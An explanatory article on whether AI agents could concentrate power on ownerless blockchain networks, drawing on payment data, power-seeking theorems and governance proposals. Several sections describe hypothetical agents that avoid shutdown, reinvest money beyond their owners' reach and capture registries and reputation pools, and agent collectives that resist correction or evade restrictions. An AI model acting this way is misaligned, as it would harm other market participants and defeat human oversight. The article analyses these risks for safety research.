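# How AI agents could concentrate power in decentralised systems, and how that could be detected and limited

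## What it means for an AI agent to gain power where nobody is in charge

An AI agent is software, usually built around a language model, that plans, acts through tools and adjusts to the results. Since 2025, developers have been giving agents their own budgets, and some of that money moves over networks that no company or state runs. On those networks, an agent can pay for data, rent processors and hire other agents, and it may be dealing with software whose owner is unknown.

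One firm or a small group sometimes comes to dominate a market of human traders, and courts and regulators exist partly to deal with that. A network without an owner has no such authority. Researchers draw on AI safety, economics and the study of blockchains to examine whether AI agents could come to dominate such a network, and what could detect or stop them. The literature is young, and much of it consists of proposals and models.

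### What an agent needs in order to trade

A language model alone only turns text into more text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes two layers of software around the model. The harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back in, so that the system plans, acts and observes in a loop. The framework's definition of an agent requires this loop. The scaffold gives the model tools, memory and access to outside services.

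To trade, an agent also needs computing power, which somebody has to pay for, and a means of payment. Payment has been the difficult part, because banks open accounts for people and firms, and card fees are too high for small sums. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a standard charge of 2.9% plus 30 cents per online purchase, which far exceeds the price of a request that costs a tenth of a cent.

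Blockchains avoid both obstacles. A blockchain is a ledger shared by many computers, which accept new entries by a fixed procedure so that no single bookkeeper can rewrite it. An account, called a wallet, is essentially a pair of cryptographic keys. The public key produces an address where anyone can send money, and whoever has the private key can sign payments out. The network cannot check whether that is a person, a company or a program. Such networks are permissionless, meaning that any person or program can use them without approval or proof of identity. Agents mostly pay in stablecoins, which are tokens designed to hold the value of a dollar.

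In a market where agents buy and sell computing time, one agent might have spare hours on rented graphics processors while another needs an hour to analyse satellite images. They could settle the purchase without a person approving any step by using x402, a payment protocol that the crypto exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. Hodge (2026) describes the steps in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs. The buyer's software requests the hour, and the seller's server replies with a price and the long-unused web status code 402, "Payment Required". The buyer then repeats the request with a signed authorisation attached. A go-between, called the facilitator, checks the signature, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network's fee.

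For a bigger trade, the two agents could use a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds and moves funds by fixed rules. The buyer might deposit the price of a thousand hours in a contract that releases payment for each job on proof that it is finished and refunds the rest after a week. The agents then have to trust the code instead of each other, and the contract can act only on evidence that reaches the blockchain.

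Whoever operates an agent's machine can normally read its memory, copy the agent's private key and take its money. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that keeps keys hidden even from the operator. The chip can also sign a statement of which program is running inside, so that strangers can check it. The operator can still shut the machine down, and everyone has to trust the chip's maker. Even so, an agent whose key is protected this way could hold money that no human can withdraw. That would be a step towards a self-sovereign agent, one that earns and spends enough to keep itself running without a human sponsor.

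### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. The computing market would then sit inside a single cloud company, where departments' agents would trade hours with each other. If one of them hoarded processors, an engineer would change its permissions. Under federated governance, several organisations accept a shared set of rules. The agents of ten firms might trade hours on an exchange, which could suspend a member whose agent misbehaved. In an open environment, agents of many principals (the people or organisations they act for) interact over public infrastructure, and no party governs the whole.

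Inside one organisation, agents trust each other because of their origin, and in a federation they do so because they share a common framework. In an open system, an agent verifies what it can and distrusts the rest.

The hoarder is a much harder problem there because nobody can suspend it. Sellers can refuse to serve its address, but it can come back under another. Reid and colleagues point out that dismissal and liability constrain human employees but not agents with transient identities. No participant has a duty to watch the whole market, and participants often lack the information to do so, yet some of the failures that worry Reid and colleagues appear only at the scale of a population. Any governance comes from participants who voluntarily adopt common standards and build registries or reputation systems to support them.

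One way to keep agents out of such places would be to seal agent markets off from the human economy, wholly or in part. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) think this is possible by design but unlikely by default, because the degree of separation depends on everyone's choices together and no single actor can complete it. Their argument is about where things are heading, and the firms that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 were much more cautious. Those firms seldom connected agents to one another on purpose, and they kept customer-facing agents to narrow tasks. But consumers who run general-purpose agents at home have no compliance department to restrain them.

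### Wealth, market share, infrastructure and power

People who worry about agents "taking over" a market may mean different things, such as gaining wealth or gaining market share. Wealth is what an agent owns, which in the computing market means the balance in its wallet and the processor hours it has prepaid. Market share is the portion of trade that passes through it. An agent could have a large balance but buy almost nothing, and so have little effect on the market.

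Control of shared infrastructure is another kind of power. Suppose that one agent owns no processors but runs the directory in which buyers look up sellers and read their ratings. It might earn very little, but it could still ruin a seller by removing its entry. Lasting influence of this kind over the registries, markets and reputation systems on which all agents rely is called substrate capture.

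Power, in the sociologist Max Weber's standard sense, is the ability to get one's way against resistance. Wealth, market share and infrastructure can all lead to power, but none guarantees it. An agent that sells 60 of every 100 computing hours has little power if its rivals have another 100 idle, because buyers can switch to them if it raises its price. An agent with only 30 hours to sell has more power if buyers need 100 hours and all the other sellers together can offer only 80. Buyers must then get the remaining 20 hours from that agent or go without, so it can charge more for them.

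This is why monopolisation is best defined by its effect, which is that one agent, group or owner gains so large a share of a resource that others depend on it or are shut out. No fixed percentage marks the point at which this happens. Power is also hard to observe for the same reason. Shares can be taken from a ledger and summarised in a concentration index, but dependence becomes visible only when someone tries to refuse what the dominant party wants.

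*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined the x402 network's payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase incubated, and found that a single facilitator relayed 63.54% of them. A facilitator keeps none of the money it passes on, so this one has a large share of a shared service without the wealth that moves through it. It is less clear that this share gives it power, because Ling and colleagues identified 30 facilitators, and a seller that one of them turned away could presumably go to another. Hodge found that 99.6% of the value settled in one stablecoin, USDC. Its issuer, the company Circle, can freeze the balance at any address, and an agent has no means of resisting that. Circle, an ordinary company, may well have the clearest power over agents on a network that supposedly has no one in charge.

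### Who might hold it

Suppose that agents make 60% of all sales in the computing market. That whole share could belong to one agent, a single running system with its own memory and wallet, which grew by trading well or ruthlessly. In that case, only one system would have to be stopped.

Power could also be held by sixty copies of one agent, each with a 1% share. Reid and colleagues count every running copy as a separate agent because each has its own context, but they stress that copies share their flaws, so one fault repeats across the whole population. Copies would share strategies too, so sixty that react alike to the same prices might all raise theirs on the same morning without exchanging a message. The copies may be openly identified as copies. If one party passes them off as unrelated sellers, it is carrying out a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many separate participants.

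A group of different agents is harder to identify. They may run on different models and act for different principals, yet still come to favour one another, by agreement or through habits that benefit them. No member has to be large, and switching one off may change little, because the advantage comes from how the members deal with one another.

Power may also belong to the person or firm behind the agents, who may use them merely as tools. Tomašev and colleagues cite early experiments in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users. In that case, the gain goes to whoever can afford the better assistant. Courts can act against a firm if they can find it.

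It is hard to detect when one operator controls many wallets. Public registries let people declare that an agent's address is theirs, but Hodge notes that the declaration is voluntary and most participants make none. Ling and colleagues instead looked for wallets with a common source of funds and grouped them by operator. It takes the 112 busiest paying wallets on Base to account for more than half of all payments, but only three operators once the wallets are grouped. One operator, lnpay, had 337 wallets, each with a starting balance of 40 or 50 dollars from the same funder. These wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, and 98% of the money that arrived there went back to the funder. The wallets are certainly not independent buyers, but Ling and colleagues do not call the activity a sham outright, because a company that keeps wallets for clients could leave a similar trail.

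### How large the agent economy is

AI agents appear to make many payments, most of them very small. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports figures from the analytics firm Chainalysis showing that Base had carried only about 1,500 x402 payments by the middle of 2025, and that the running total passed 138 million in the third quarter of 2026. Over 87% of them were for less than ten cents. Using data from August 2026, Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 agent identities in a public registry and 11.64 million x402 payments on Base in 30 days. Those payments totalled $639,049, an average of about five and a half cents each.

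None of these counts shows that an agent made the payments, because any script can go through the same steps and leave the same record. Inflating the total also costs almost nothing, because the facilitator covers the fee. Ling and colleagues studied 136.7 million payments made from September 2025 to June 2026, and estimate that reproducing them all would cost about $356,000 in fees. They class 21% of the payments as fictitious. Nearly all of these came from three wallets that paid themselves about 27 million times before stopping, within two seconds of one another, in November 2025. Another 64% of the payments moved within clusters of linked wallets. Of the $44.1 million that changed hands, only $187,861 demonstrably reached an outside seller that they could name. Independent trade could account for as much as $20.3 million, but the exact amount between those two figures can't be determined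 from the ledger.

Hodge estimated how much of the money came from agents. He started with TRM's total of $52.7 million across 198.9 million settlements on three blockchains since May 2025, which overlaps heavily with the other totals and should not be added to them. He removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers, which left $25.62 million. Under a lenient test, he counted every payer whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in amount. A stricter test also required activity over several months, plus either an entry in an agent registry or payments to more than one seller. He found that agents accounted for between 0.6% and 7.5% of that $25.62 million, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over the whole period. Hodge concedes that his tests may miss agents that repeatedly buy one service at one price.

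A looser counting rule can make the total far larger. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counted every x402-type payment on five blockchains in August. Almost all the money had gone through a single bridge, a service that moves funds between blockchains. Agents accounted for no more than tens of thousands of dollars.

Agents also shop by more conventional means. BTC-ECHO's *USDC im Aufwind?* (2026) reports that Circle expects cards to be used for purchases started by consumers and stablecoins for payments between machines. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that daily spending through an agent wallet from the payments company Stripe grew nearly 80-fold between early September and mid-November 2026, from a low starting point. Stripe gave no absolute sums. In the last week of October, agents placed around 500 of some 320 million Uber rides and orders. These channels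 also have gatekeepers. JPMorgan Chase, for example, has barred outside agents from logging in to accounts with customers' credentials.

On the permissionless side, Hodge estimates that agents move $5,000 to $11,000 a month through x402, which is in line with his strict test. If that is even roughly right, one agent with a budget of $12,000 a month could outspend all the others combined. It would then account for most agent spending on the most widely used agent-payment network, but it would have hardly any power over anyone, because the sellers were managing with almost no income from agents before it arrived.

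## The case that agents will accumulate power by default

AI agents currently move so little money over open networks that none of them could dominate much. The case for worrying anyway is a prediction, and it doesn't depend on anyone building a greedy agent. It has four steps:

1. Money and computing power help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to gather them.
2. Where agents compete, those that reinvest their earnings will outlast and outnumber those that don't.
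3. The winners can spend their gains on influence over the registries, ratings and customs that all agents rely on.
4. A group of agents can do all this on a scale that no single member could manage.

### Why almost any goal makes resources useful

Here, an agent has a goal if its behaviour tends to bring about a particular state of affairs, whether or not it feels or desires anything. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. Steve Omohundro argued for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares built a formal model of it in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016).

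An agent that analyses satellite images and one that screens molecules for a drug company have unrelated goals, but both need processor hours. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call this the resource constraint thesis in *How to Count AIs*, a proposal for bringing AI agents under the law. They point out that more computing power lets an agent think more, whereas more food doesn't do the same for a person. An agent needs processors to run at all, and with more of them it can run more copies of itself, reason for longer and remember more. The authors also count legal permissions, such as a licence to operate heavy machinery, as resources, because a permission can open up a line of business just as money can.

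*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) sets out to prove something close to the claim that most goals make it best to hold on to resources. It uses Markov decision processes, a standard model of choice over time. The model has a finite set of states and a set of actions that move the agent between them, sometimes by chance. A reward function gives each state a number for how well it serves the agent's goal. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, represents the agent's patience. A reward one step later counts for γ times as much. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that maximises total discounted reward.

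Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it at a state *s*, they take many possible reward functions *R* from some distribution *D*, work out how well an optimal agent could do from *s* under each one, and average the results. They write the measure in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word:

$$\text{POWER}_{D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

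Here *V\** is the most reward an agent can collect from *s* onwards if *R* is its goal. The formula subtracts the reward of the agent's current state, since the agent cannot control it. The fraction in front keeps the result finite for very patient agents.

Suppose, for example, that an agent in the computing market has some money. It can sign a non-refundable contract that leads to a single final outcome, A, or keep the money for now and later choose any one of three final outcomes, B, C or D. If the reward of every state is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that has reached A has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that still has the money has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. If it had *n* outcomes to choose from, its POWER would be *n*/(*n*+1).

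Keeping the money is also the better choice for most goals. If only the final outcome counts, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to have the highest reward. Three of them require the agent to keep the money, so that choice is optimal three times in four. Replacing the uniform distribution with any other continuous one gives the same answer, as long as the rewards are independent and identically distributed.

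The probability that keeping the money is optimal depends on how much the agent discounts future rewards. If it discounts them, the reward for the waiting period also counts, and with uniformly drawn rewards the probability is 1/2 + γ/4, where γ is the discount factor. The two choices are equally likely to be best for an agent that looks only one step ahead (γ = 0), and the probability approaches 3/4 only for a very patient agent (γ close to 1).

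The general theorems count rearrangements of rewards instead of drawing rewards at random. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 orders. In 6 of them A gets the highest reward, and in the other 18 the agent does best to keep the money. Turner and colleagues prove that a similar pattern holds whenever the options available after one action contain a copy of those available after another, provided that the two sets are suitably separate. For any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the action with more options as favour the other. When they write that "most" reward functions make power-seeking optimal, they mean most rearrangements in this sense.

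They apply the same reasoning to shutdown. A terminal state is one that an agent can never leave. An agent that maximises its average reward over the long run will usually avoid any given terminal state, because it could end up in many other states instead. In the game Pac-Man, most reward functions make it best to avoid the ghosts, even though hardly any of those functions resemble the game's actual score. For an agent that pays for its own processors, an empty wallet is a terminal state.

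### What the theorems leave open

The count gives equal weight to all rearrangements of the rewards. Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote that some may be more likely than others in practice. This matters a great deal, because developers and users choose an agent's goal, and they mostly want something specific. If nine customers in ten want exactly outcome A, then an agent that serves its customer well signs the contract nine times in ten, regardless of the 18 orders out of 24.

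Real agents don't behave optimally, but this is a less serious worry because *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to a much wider class of decision-makers. A procedure is retargetable, roughly, if changing one of its settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. An agent that sometimes picks the second-best option can still be retargetable, and so can any procedure whose choices depend on the expected utility of outcomes. If one action can lead to more outcomes than another, more settings will favour it. But this is still a count of possible settings, and people don't choose settings at random.

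Optimal behaviour can also differ from POWER-seeking. POWER is an average over goals, so a state that is extremely valuable for a few goals can score highly even if it has no value for most. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions. Their long-run theorem concerns where a patient agent tends to end up, and they warn that it doesn't show which route the agent takes.

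Two philosophers have argued that the theorems show less than many readers assume. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow found that an agent with randomly selected desires would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or allow more choices later. He found no such bias towards the other instrumental goals on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's list, which include acquiring resources. In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), David Thorstad argued that the leading theorems fail to establish that artificial agents are likely to seek power in a way that would disempower humanity.

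An agent that declines to spend its money keeps its options open without making anyone else worse off. To dominate the computing market, it would have to get processors that other agents also want, and those agents would respond, perhaps by outbidding it, refusing to trade with it or forming an alliance. Turner's model has one agent in an environment with fixed rules, so it doesn't include such strategic responses. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but they add that they don't yet understand formally when POWER-seeking disempowers anyone else.

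Jacob Stavrianos and Alexander Turner tried to fill this gap in *Generalizing POWER to Multi-Agent Games* (2021). They define a player's POWER as the payoff from its best reply to the other players' fixed strategies, averaged over its possible goals. Suppose the players are dividing a fixed total of 100. A player's best reply earns it at least as much as it gets now, so the players' POWER adds up to at least 100. The sum is exactly 100 when no player can do better by changing strategy, and while that holds, one player can gain POWER only if another loses it. If some player could do better, the sum is above 100, and a player may be able to gain POWER without another losing any.

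In *Misalignment-by-Default in Multi-Agent Systems* (2022), Edouard Harris and Simon Suo simulated two agents on a small grid, one representing a human and the other an AI that learns much faster. When the two had unrelated goals, positions that gave the AI more POWER tended to give the human less. The small grid probably encouraged conflict, and the simulation had no trade. Few markets divide a fixed total, because buyers and sellers usually both gain from a trade.

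So the first step holds in a narrower form, which is that a patient agent will usually do better with more money if its goal is open-ended enough for money to serve it in several ways. The theorems don't show that an agent with a closed task will accumulate anything, or that any agent will take what belongs to others. Experiments on whether existing agents take resources nobody gave them are a better guide to that.

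### How competition could favour agents that reinvest

The second step would matter even if the first failed completely, because selection depends on the results agents get, even if neither they nor the people involved want power. Suppose a hundred agents sell computing time. Ninety of them pay out their profits to their owners every night. The other ten spend theirs on more processors, perhaps only because a developer never wrote the payout function. If the new processors earn more than they cost, those ten agents will supply a growing share of the market, and other developers will copy their settings.

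Selection of this kind happens only when agents differ, pass on their differences, and fare better or worse because of them. Software passes on differences unusually well because copies are exact and take almost no resources to make.

A feedback loop between capability and wealth drives the process. Arbel and colleagues describe an agent that manages the stock of a warehouse. If it does the job well, its resources grow, and it can spend them on better management tools and on more of the goods that tend to run out, which helps it do the job better still. If it does badly and the money runs out, the warehouse is empty and the agent can't pay for the processors it runs on.

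The loop can break in several places. The agent has to earn more than it costs to run, which is far from guaranteed when rivals sell the same service. It also has to find something to buy that increases its earnings, and extra processors add little if it already has more processor hours than it can sell. Finally, whoever controls the agent's wallet has to leave the money there. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that a human owner might take all the assets as dividends and close the business, although the owner of a profitable agent would have reason to keep it running. An owner who withdraws the profits breaks the agent's loop but may start a similar one of their own.

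An agent that keeps its private key in protected hardware that its owner can't access wouldn't have that problem. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency, but treats the question of which dangers are realistic as open for research.

Arbel and colleagues also make a selection argument, but it supports a different conclusion. They propose a new legal entity called the algorithmic corporation, which humans own and AI agents run. Anyone with the corporation's digital key can spend its property. Suppose one agent in such a corporation has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul and another to Copenhagen. If both have full access to the account, each has a reason to spend the money before the other does, and the corporation soon goes bankrupt. Over time, the surviving corporations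 would be those whose agents work toward the same goals.

This is a reason to expect the survivors to have coherent goals, but not to expect them to accumulate power. A corporation that guarded its key carefully and paid out all its profit each month would survive just as well. Competition would favour accumulation only if being larger helped an agent survive. That could happen if large reserves carried an agent through bad months, or if processors were so scarce that the richest bidder got them all. Both are plausible, but neither follows from competition alone.

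Selection also favours whatever traits the market rewards, good or bad. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) warns that careful agents could lose business to careless ones, because safety checks use computing power and slow an agent down. It proposes safety certificates that would let careful agents charge higher prices. By the same logic, a market that charged more for each additional processor would favour agents that stay small.

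The second step therefore holds only under certain conditions, and there is little sign that agents on open networks meet them yet. Hodge estimates that agents spend a few thousand dollars a month through x402, which gives selection almost nothing to act on. Even if the conditions did hold, a persistent advantage might level off well short of dominance, depending on how it grows.

### How wealth could turn into influence over the rules

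An agent can lose a large balance, but if it spends that balance on a position in the infrastructure that others use, its influence may outlast the money. This would be substrate capture. Nobody has documented agents doing this, so what follows describes how it might work in the computing market.

A rich agent could gain power by filling a public tool registry with its own tools. An agent that needs to sharpen a blurred satellite image, for example, searches the registry and picks a tool from the top of the results. If the rich agent published two thousand nearly identical tools under different names, almost every search would lead to one of them. Other agents would then build their own services on these tools. After a year, removing the tools would break half the market, so the registry's maintainer would hesitate to do it. The rich agent could then raise its prices or change what its tools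 do.

A reputation pool is a shared record of ratings from past trades, which buyers consult before choosing a seller. A group of agents can buy from one another and leave high ratings, paying little more than the network fees. A newcomer with no ratings gets no customers, and so never earns any ratings. Some protections against fraud could make it even harder for newcomers to compete. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents should deposit a bond before they take on high-stakes tasks and lose it if they misbehave. An agent with a large balance can post bonds for many jobs at once, while a poor newcomer can't afford one.

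Norms are harder to see. A norm here is a habit that most agents follow although no program enforces it, such as paying in advance or trying one particular seller first. Agents can pick up habits from shared databases that they search for examples before acting. Tomašev and colleagues describe how an agent that floods such a database with repetitive entries makes searches less accurate and more expensive for everyone else. They propose a fee that rises with redundancy, so adding an entry that is 95% redundant would cost a lot. They treat the flood as pollution, but it could also persuade other agents to adopt a habit. If most of the examples show agents paying one seller in advance, later agents may well treat that as normal procedure. The fee might not deter a wealthy seller, who could treat it as an advertising expense.

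In some blockchain projects, wealth gives even more direct influence over the rules. Token holders vote on changes to the software in proportion to their holdings, so an agent can gain votes by buying tokens.

The systems that police agents could also become targets. Tomašev and colleagues accept that policing an agent market requires some central machinery, such as a directory of identities and a way to suspend offenders. A powerful company or a group of agents that captured this machinery could switch off the safeguards or use them against rivals. A network with no central machinery avoids this danger but has nobody to remove the two thousand tools.

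The main objection to the third step is that participants can leave. A registry is only a database, and if one becomes useless, someone can start another. Influence over shared infrastructure lasts only where leaving is hard, for example because all the buyers use the old registry and no seller wants to be first to move. This happens with platforms that people use. It could happen less often among agents, since software can search five registries as easily as one. But it could happen more often if thousands of copies of one model have the same default registry.

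Reid and colleagues list the capture of shared infrastructure among the failures of agent populations that concern them. They present many of these failures as system-level counterparts of malfunctions that AI safety researchers already worry about in single systems, so the idea rests partly on analogy. The x402 network has a dominant facilitator and a dominant stablecoin, but people built both. The third step is a credible mechanism that so far lacks an example, and it applies to human owners at least as well as to agents.

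### What a group could do that no member can

So far the agent that gains power could be a single system, but a group of agents could also gain power, which changes what one would have to look for. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a single system that can do any task that people routinely do. Tomašev and colleagues argue that it may arrive first as a patchwork of many narrower agents that can do all these tasks together, although none can do them all alone.

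One example is a financial report. One agent takes the request and divides up the work. A second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts revenue and income figures from the documents, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends. The first agent then assembles the report, which none of the four could have produced alone. With enough specialists and a good way to find them, the same arrangement could handle far more kinds of work.

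They expect economics to push in this direction. The most capable models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough, which creates demand for specialists. Agents also have advantages over human staff in working together, because they can exchange information very quickly, many may be copies of one model, and one coordinating agent can deal with every member directly instead of through layers of managers. Common protocols, which let agents from different developers use each other's tools and services, make specialists easier to find. If connecting agents remains expensive, the network will stay sparse and a patchwork AGI will take longer to form.

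A patchwork AGI might form without anybody noticing. The group's skills could accumulate gradually, or a new program for distributing tasks could suddenly make an existing population of agents much more capable. Tomašev and colleagues would also count a group that included people hired for narrow jobs, such as physical work, as a weaker kind of patchwork AGI if the agents set the objectives and coordinated the work.

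They fear that such a collective would quickly outcompete the rest of the market, then use what it gained to resist correction if its behaviour turned out to be harmful. In the computing market, it might buy most of the spare hours, use them to win most of the analysis contracts, and have some of its members look for ways around any restriction.

The argument that a group of agents can be more capable than any one of its members is fairly convincing. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues still described the skills of individual agents as "jagged", strong in some areas and weak in others. Agents in a group can fill one another's gaps, as people in organisations often do. But better individual agents would weaken the case for a patchwork of agents, because one system that could do a whole task would not need the others.

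The part of the argument about resisting correction is much weaker. The four agents that write the financial report have a joint capability but no joint aim beyond the report, so nothing in the arrangement would resist being shut down. Markets are similar, in that grain traders together feed cities that none of them could feed alone, though no collective will directs them. Tomašev and colleagues expect some agents to form groups that act as a unit, as a company does, and others to interact through prices, as traders do. Only groups that act as a unit could set out to resist correction.

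Arbel's selection argument offers one way that a loose collection of agents could become a unit. Agents in a patchwork with a shared treasury have to agree on how to spend it, or the money runs out. A hundred specialists with separate wallets and owners would not face that pressure. They might still do harm together, for example by all raising prices at once, but they would have no common funds to defend the arrangement and little reason to defend it if a better offer came along. A shared treasury is therefore a more worrying sign than a large number of cooperating agents.

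Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a society of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI. One large model's inner workings are opaque, but messages and payments between agents pass through channels that an overseer could watch, slow down or close. They have in mind a market whose designers control what goes in and out and can require every agent to register under a verified owner before it trades. In an open environment, payments may still be visible on a public ledger, but messages usually aren't, and an agent can trade without registering anywhere.

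## The case that competition will disperse power, or that owners will hold it

Anyone who expects agents to accumulate power by default has to assume that rivals will be too weak to hold a successful agent back, and that its owner won't take the money it makes. Some critics argue that many competing agents will keep one another in check. Others argue that an agent is an instrument, so any power it gains belongs to the person or company behind it.

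### Many services instead of one mind

The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler made the most detailed argument for competition in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), years before agents had wallets. He starts from what people pay AI systems to do, such as translating a text or designing a part. No single service needs every skill, so developers build many systems with different skills and combine them. AI can increasingly develop new services too, so the collection could eventually do anything a general intelligence could. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services. Nobody would need to build a single self-improving agent with every skill. In his newsletter, Clark (2026, *Import AI 441*) credits Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that the first truly powerful AI would be a set of interacting services.

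Drexler accepts that extra resources would be useful to an agent with an open-ended, long-lasting goal, but he thinks practical tasks are nearly always limited in scope and time, or could be. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, and making it more intelligent would not give it one. Gathering extra resources for such a task is wasteful, and developers can remove the habit by training a system to work efficiently. An agent hired to sharpen 500 satellite images by Friday for $20 gains nothing by reserving processors for next year.

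Even a narrow task can call for unlimited resources. Drexler recalls a remark by the AI researcher Marvin Minsky that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery, since "best possible" sets no limit on what the player uses. The image job stays small because it has a budget and a deadline. Most paid work has both, and Drexler argues that managing other systems does too, including asking users what they want, choosing which systems to use and upgrading them.

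An owner who tells an agent to make as much money as possible sets no such limit. Drexler concedes that people may build "money-maximizers" and that these would be particularly difficult to deal with. They are an obvious thing to build on a permissionless network. His argument is therefore much stronger for agents hired to do jobs than for agents run for profit.

Systems could also accumulate resources without seeking them, because systems that provide value tend to get more. Drexler calls such tendencies tropisms, a term for a plant's growth towards light. He says that attributing a will to them would be much like attributing one to an economy. That seems right, but domination doesn't require a will, since sellers that merely reinvest their profits could still end up with most of the market.

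Drexler also expects any one AI system to exist among others whose combined abilities exceed its own. He argues that an ability gives an agent overwhelming power only if it has an effective monopoly on that ability. For example, an agent that discovers a flaw in a smart contract could drain the contract's funds, but not if other agents had already found the flaw and warned users to move their money. Engineers already have rival teams propose designs, review them and attack them in tests. Drexler expects these methods to keep working however capable AI systems become.

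Tomašev and colleagues argue that many agents may also be easier to oversee than one opaque model. For example, a rule that no buyer may take more than a tenth of the day's processor hours works the same way whatever the hours are for. But they also acknowledge a "problem of many hands", in which many agents contribute to a harm and it is hard to say which of them was responsible. A rule about processor hours also needs somebody to enforce it, and an open environment may have nobody to do so.

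### Cheap specialists and free entry

Cost gives specialists an advantage. Suppose a general-purpose agent charges ten cents to sharpen an image and a specialist charges one cent. A buyer with 10,000 images saves $900 by using the specialist. Tomašev and colleagues think specialists would keep an advantage even if the most capable models became much cheaper, because specialised models might still cost slightly less. They think general intelligence could be a "state of affairs" in a mature economy of agents, with people mainly directing and checking the work.

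Combining specialists also compounds their errors. If a job passes through four agents and each gets its part right 95% of the time, the whole job is right only about 81% of the time. A generalist that got the whole job right 90% of the time could charge more and still win customers.

Specialists can also become powerful within their specialities. If only one agent can remove a certain kind of blur from satellite images, everyone who needs this depends on that agent, however small it is. Something also has to match jobs to specialists. Tomašev and colleagues expect much of the progress in AI to come from better routers, the systems that send each task to a suitable agent. A router that handled most of the jobs in a market would determine which specialists got any work.

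Economists usually expect a very profitable seller to attract competitors. Suppose an agent buys processor hours for $1.00, adds some software and sells them for $1.50. Another developer notices and starts a similar agent that charges $1.40, and a third charges $1.30. The price keeps falling until it barely covers costs, and the first agent then has no surplus to reinvest.

Software is getting easier to imitate. Kirgis (2026), in *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI*, writes that AI coding assistants can build any digital product a person can describe, so someone who hates Word can have a new text editor. Copying also lets a successful agent multiply, but its rivals can copy it too if they can see what it does. On a public blockchain, they can see its payments but not its instructions or memory.

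A market can support fewer competitors when it costs more to stay in it. Suppose the sellers of computing time together earn $12,000 a month more than the hours cost them. The market then has room for at most 120 sellers if each has fixed costs of $100 a month, and at most three if each has fixed costs of $4,000. The real numbers would be lower, since competition shrinks the $12,000. Deposits, certificates and the wait for good ratings add to sellers' costs.

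Entry also erodes profits only where newcomers can supply the same thing. Kirgis names the physical world as the remaining obstacle, and a coding assistant can't produce a graphics processor. If processors are scarce, a hundred resellers may compete their margins down to nothing while the owner of the processors raises the hourly price. The resellers' market would look competitive, but the profit would have moved to their supplier.

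### Making defence easier than attack

Small participants also have to be able to protect themselves. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, has built a political programme around this idea. His *d/acc* (2025) argues for speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers and don't give power to a central authority. Where attack is easier than defence, he expects constant conflict and eventually rule by the strongest. Someone may also offer to protect everyone else and then keep power permanently.

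Something similar could happen in the computing market. A small seller that can't tell honest buyers from thieves may move to a large platform that screens them, and then depend on that platform. It can stay independent if it can check buyers cheaply itself. Among other tools, Buterin recommends zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A buyer could use one to prove that it had enough money for a job without showing its whole balance.

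The objection that Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety researchers. If highly capable AI is only a few years away, there may not be time to build the defences, so governments would also have to slow down the dangerous technologies. His first answer is legal liability for harm. If that proved too weak, even Buterin, a leading advocate of decentralisation, would want a central switch that could cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. In one design, industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an approval every week.

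Buterin has also come to think that power needs more help to disperse than it used to. ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes ‘Adversarial Interoperability’ Strategy to Combat Monopolies* reports his view that power used to stay in balance partly because organisations became less efficient as they grew. His remedy, adversarial interoperability, generally means connecting new products to a dominant company's system without its permission. Agents could make the problem worse, because a group that doesn't need layers of managers may not lose efficiency in the same way as it grows.

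The forum post *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* raises the possibility that large groups have an inherent advantage, because they can build everything small groups can and more. Its example is the solar panel, which small groups can trade and use but only a large group can manufacture. Language models are similar, because a small firm can run one but few firms can afford to train one from scratch.

### Why many agents may not be independent

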